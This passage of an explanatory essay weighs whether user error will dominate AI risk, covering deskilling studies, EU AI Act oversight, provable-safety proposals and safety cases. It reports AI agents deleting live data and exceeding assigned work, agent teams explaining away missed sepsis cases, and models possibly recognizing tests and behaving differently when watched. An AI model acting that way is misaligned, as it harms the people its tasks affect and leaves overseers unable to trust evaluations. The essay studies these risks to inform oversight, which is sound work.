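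A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
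|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's performance was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so a temporary loss of attention could have affected the Polish results but not the Norwegian ones. The Norwegian trial also doesn't rule out a modest loss, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, close to the Polish result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study as the only direct evidence on clinicians' skills after exposure to AI, and called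 it an early signal.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses several of these problems for systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and some regulated products, such as many medical devices. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and requires that the overseer be able to "remain aware" of it.

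Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This brings those people closer to the position of licensed operators, but the Act creates no examination or licence.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard. In experiments by Skitka and colleagues, training people about the bias did not help them notice what the computer had missed. For most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act also requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate verification matters because two-person crews in the Skitka experiments did no better than people working alone.

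These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An AI system that marks polyps would probably fall under the later date. A lawyer's chatbot and an ordinary coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the oversight rules would not have covered either *Mata v. Avianca* or the Replit deletion.

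## The argument that user error will dominate the remaining AI risk

Lawyers file invented citations, and programmers approve dangerous commands. If engineers make AI components much more reliable, errors like these could make up most of the risk that is left, as many people believe happened in aviation. The argument has four premises:

1. Proofs can make the components of AI systems highly reliable.
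2. Authorized users will still make harmful errors.
3. Proofs about components do not cover those errors.
4. No other measure will reduce users' errors as fast as proofs reduce component faults.

Therefore, user error will dominate the remaining risk.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because component faults and user errors are not the only sources of harm. Attackers misuse AI on purpose, and developers write specifications that a component can meet while doing damage. Suppose component faults cause 90 units of harm a year, user errors 10 and everything else 20. Suppose also that proofs then halve the harm from component faults every year, while better design cuts the harm from user errors by 10% a year.

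| | Start | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component faults | 90 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| User errors | 10 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Everything else | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| User errors' share of the total | 8% | 20% | 15% |

User errors overtake component faults in the fourth year, but they never make up much more than a fifth of the total. The argument holds only if misuse and all other sources of harm shrink as well.

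### How much of an AI system proofs could cover

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest case for proofs in *Provably safe systems*. They want AI software to carry a proof that it meets its specification, and they want hardware to run only software that has one. Checking a proof takes little computation, and no machine can prove a false theorem, however intelligent it is. People could therefore rely on a proof from an AI system they did not trust. Tegmark and Omohundro call this the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

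One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus and drones to spread it. Under their scheme, the design software would produce only sequences it could prove safe, and the DNA synthesizer and the drones would each need a proof of safety to operate.

They don't expect to prove much about current language models, because they consider the inner workings too messy. Instead, AI would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code that a computer can verify. The plan would therefore make AI reliable largely by replacing neural networks, the learned systems behind today's chatbots. Anyone who expects companies to keep deploying neural networks has less reason to accept the first premise.

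Both men also belong to a larger group that proposed a more flexible version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, with a safety specification and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification in that model. For the pump, the world model would describe the pipes, the motor and what the operator might do. The specification might allow one burst in a million hours, and the verifier would have to show that the controller stays within that limit.

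Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

But a guarantee is only as good as its world model, and small errors in the model add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* at each of *n* steps, a specification that engineers have proved will hold in the real world with a probability of at least

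(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

A 1,000-step task has a 99.9% chance of finishing without error if the chance of error at each step, *ε*, is one in a million, but only a 37% chance if *ε* is one in a thousand.

Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proposals involving proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in biology, since scientists don't know what much of our RNA does. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. Other critics point out that nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot hurt anyone. Such a proof would be worth a lot of money, so its absence suggests that it is very hard to produce.

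Supporters answer that some critics have attacked a stronger claim than the approach requires. Martinez Suñe points out that the approach does not depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This is a good defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but it works less well for Tegmark and Omohundro, who write about harmful things that an AI "provably cannot do".

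Tegmark and Omohundro also expect AI to make proofs easy to produce. AI has become far better at mathematics since 2023, so this prediction looks right for software. Easier proofs would help much less in biology, because a better theorem prover cannot supply missing facts about cells.

So proofs could plausibly make the conventional software around a model very reliable, including the parts that check permissions and protect backups. That would help, because this software played a part in most of the coding-agent failures that Zhong and colleagues collected. Using proofs to make the model itself reliable is harder.

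### Misalignment as an unsolved component fault

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. If the model is a component, misalignment is a component fault, and no company can yet prove its models are free of misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from evidence instead. It makes eight claims to support its view that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and its evidence includes tests, experience with earlier models and monitoring of how staff use the current ones. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that shows up everywhere without anyone having noticed. But it admits that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had raised this concern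 in March about Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model.

In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the newer argument. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

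This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, although METR says the company redacted nothing and its feedback changed none of the conclusions. Since Anthropic could have blocked the review, the criticisms in it are probably not too harsh.

If the risk from AI models is low mainly because they can't do much harm yet, it could rise as they become more capable, even if users behave as before. In the popular account of aviation, machines cause a smaller share of accidents as they improve. Progress in AI could instead increase the share of harm caused by the models themselves, because a more capable misaligned model can do more damage.

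### When AI agents take over the operator's job

There is good evidence that people will keep making harmful errors, such as approving a dangerous command, as most of Anthropic's testers did. But people can make operating errors only in work they still do. When an AI agent takes over an operator's work, the same wrong action becomes a fault in the model.

Suppose that in every million tasks, operators cause 80 accidents and equipment causes 20. Agents then take over 90% of the operators' tasks, chosen at random, and make harmful errors at the same rate as the operators did.

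| Accidents per million tasks | Operators do all the work | Agents do 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' errors | 80 | 8 |
| Agents' errors | 0 | 72 |
| Equipment failures | 20 | 20 |
| All accidents | 100 | 100 |

Human error falls from 80% of accidents to 8%, and nobody is any safer.

Teams of agents can also develop a problem familiar from human organizations. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

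No program could do both. The test used 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. To catch 95% of them, a program has to treat at least 27 patients, at an average cost of

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A budget of $1,000 per patient pays for treating only 14, at most half of the sepsis cases. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

Teams of one manager and eight programmers usually wrote programs that missed more sepsis cases than those written by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, which means they missed about 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two.

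In a second task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company that tested its team only on the news task could have concluded that the team was nearly as safe as a single agent, which would have been badly wrong for the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Each programmer agent wrote its own part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on patient data. When agents in a team noticed missed cases, they were more likely to explain them away or leave them to somebody else. The researchers recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Together, these three factors statistically accounted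 for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker in the news task, where the same factors consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

Another Claude model read the transcripts and judged what the agents had done. It had each program's results, so hindsight could have affected its judgements, much as it affected those of Fischhoff's students. To guard against this, the researchers required it to quote the transcript for every behaviour it recorded.

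Some obvious remedies, such as a group chat and having agents review one another's work, did not reliably help. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and one agent was both responsible for meeting it and authorized to change any part of the system. Telling every agent to take more initiative could backfire. Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents can also do harm by going beyond their assigned work, as they did in many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied.

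Somebody still has to set up the team of agents, and that person creates a latent condition if they put no agent in charge of safety or set two goals that cannot both be met. The researchers set incompatible goals on purpose, but a hospital manager could easily do so by accident. An investigator who looked only at the agents would then record the missed patients as a model failure. As agents take over operators' work, people make fewer operating errors, but their errors in setting goals and granting access affect more of the work.

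### Proofs and permissions that limit what users can cause

Tegmark and Omohundro would say that proofs can also guard against users' errors. The systems they want to prove safe can include social parts as well as hardware and software. They also think that proofs can "eliminate misuse", since no user can make a machine do something it provably cannot do. If this prevents sabotage, it also prevents honest mistakes, as the interlock on the pump's hatch does.

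Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and easy to understand. They suggest that engineers list things people might do and prove that the system is safe for every one of them. For a coding agent, the engineer could assume that the user approves every request, which is fairly realistic given how rarely Anthropic's testers refused. The engineer would then have to prove that the agent can't delete live data even with the user's approval.

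The argument is in tension with itself because, if engineers can prove a great deal about components, they can also build components that provably block many users' errors. Someone optimistic about proofs should therefore expect user error to fall too, at least where engineers can say exactly what the system must never do.

Developers often can't specify precisely what a safe system must do. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

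Persuasion is an even harder case. When Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a commenter asked how anyone could describe human psychology well enough to prove that an AI will not exploit it. The engineer's set of possible human behaviours would have to include everything a persuasive AI might get people to do. That might be almost anything, in which case the engineer could prove very little.

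The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on the context in which people use a model, so it is not a property of the model itself. The same command to delete a database can be routine if the database is a test copy and disastrous if it is the only copy. On this view, even a perfect proof about the model alone would leave out much of the danger. It would make more sense to prove something about the system around the model, such as which databases an agent can reach.

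Companies can limit an agent's permissions without waiting for such a proof or for a definition of harm. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year, and users approve a destructive mistake in 100 of them. If every agent can reach live data, all 100 mistakes can do serious damage. If only 5% of the tasks need live data and the company grants access only for those, about five mistakes can. Tasks that involve live data may be harder than the others, but even if a fifth of the mistakes happen in them, the number that can do serious damage falls from 100 to 20 without users being any more careful.

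A company could make this change in weeks, which counts against the premise that nothing else will reduce user error as fast as proofs reduce component faults. The history of ground proximity warnings and train protection also counts against it, because these systems probably prevented many accidents without any proof about pilots or drivers.

The premise is stronger than this suggests, though. An agent with wide access is more useful, so users and companies have a reason to loosen the limits, just as some programmers switch off Claude Code's approval prompts. People also set the permissions and can get them wrong, as Amazon did with its coding agent, Kiro.

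Permissions also don't prevent errors of judgement in the actions they allow. Software could not easily stop a lawyer from citing a real case that does not support the argument, or a doctor from accepting a wrong diagnosis. If user error does come to dominate in some fields, it will probably be in professional work like this, where the harm comes from believing a wrong answer.

### The most frequent cause and the most harmful one

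"Dominate" could mean that user errors cause most of the incidents or that they cause most of the harm. The expected harm from a cause is the number of incidents multiplied by the average harm in each, so a rare cause can outweigh a common one. These figures for an AI company's customers are invented:

| Cause | Incidents per year | Average harm | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| User errors | 9,000 | $1,000 | $9 million |
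| Ordinary software faults | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| A model failure that hits every customer at once | 0.01 | $10 billion | $100 million |

User errors cause 90% of the incidents but only 8% of the expected harm.

An incident record would probably not show how much of the risk comes from the huge failure. That failure happens once a century on average, so a record covering 50 years has about a 60% chance of not containing one. User errors would then account for 64% of the recorded harm, and the company might reasonably spend most of its safety budget on them, neglecting the cause of nearly nine-tenths of the expected harm.

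The result depends on how often the huge failure happens, which nobody can measure well. If it happens once in 10,000 years, its expected harm is only $1 million a year, and user errors cause 60% of the total expected harm. Fifty years without a huge failure would hardly help distinguish the two cases, since such a record is quite likely in both.

User errors can cause great harm, depending on what the user controls. An engineer with access to a cloud service, for example, can interrupt thousands of businesses. Many users can also make the same mistake if they all see the same misleading screen or wrong answer. Still, a fault in a widely used model reaches all its users by default, while most users' errors affect only their own work.

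Companies that worry about the worst outcomes therefore concentrate on other causes. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's August report, the report covers three ways AI could lead to catastrophe: misalignment, automated research and development, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. Leaving out ordinary user error is sensible in a report on catastrophes, but it isn't evidence that user error is a minor problem for a hospital or a law firm.

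### What a safety case should claim about users

A hospital or law firm that wants to rely on an AI system needs a safety case that covers its own staff. A common kind of claim would be that "a person reviews every action before the agent carries it out". This describes a procedure without showing how often the procedure works. A more useful claim identifies the users, the task, the error, the conditions and a limit on how often the error happens:

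"Trained staff who answer no more than 20 requests in a session approve fewer than 1% of requests to delete live data without a backup."

The organization can test this by planting dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers. If staff approved 1% of such requests, they would refuse 300 in a row only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so after 300 straight refusals the organization can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 straight refusals. These calculations assume that the planted requests resemble real ones and that staff don't recognize them. People who suspect a test may be more careful than usual, which is the same problem METR raised about AI models.

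Claims about what happens after an error are often easier to support. A company can restore a backup hundreds of times and count the failures, without the boredom that could skew a similar test of staff. If staff approve 1% of dangerous deletions and the backup fails 1% of the time, about one dangerous request in 10,000 leads to permanent loss, as long as the two failures are independent. They wouldn't be if the agent could also delete the backups, as it could at PocketOS.

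A safety case usually depends on several claims, and doubts about them add up. If a conclusion needs five claims to be true and each has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 25%. One of the claims should be that the list of possible errors is complete enough. Anthropic similarly claims that its analysis of possible misalignment threats is sufficient. For user error, this may be the hardest claim to defend, because people make mistakes that nobody expected, as the nurses at the Canadian cancer centre did.

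A safety case can also reach the right conclusion without enough evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found this in an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, on the risks of AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but considered the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. METR based its own conclusion partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research.

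A lack of reports is weaker evidence about user errors than about major advances in AI. Outsiders would probably notice if a model automated a whole field of research, but they may never hear that an employee approved a bad deletion if a colleague quietly restored the data. An organization that wants to use a clean record in its safety case first has to show that it would have found out about such errors.

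Finally, a claim about users can stop being true. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, which would make early safety estimates wrong. Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse the dangerous command as a session went on, so a claim based only on the first few prompts would have been wrong later in the same session. An organization could deal with this by planting requests for as long as the system is in use, and withdrawing the agent's access to live data if staff start approving too many of them.
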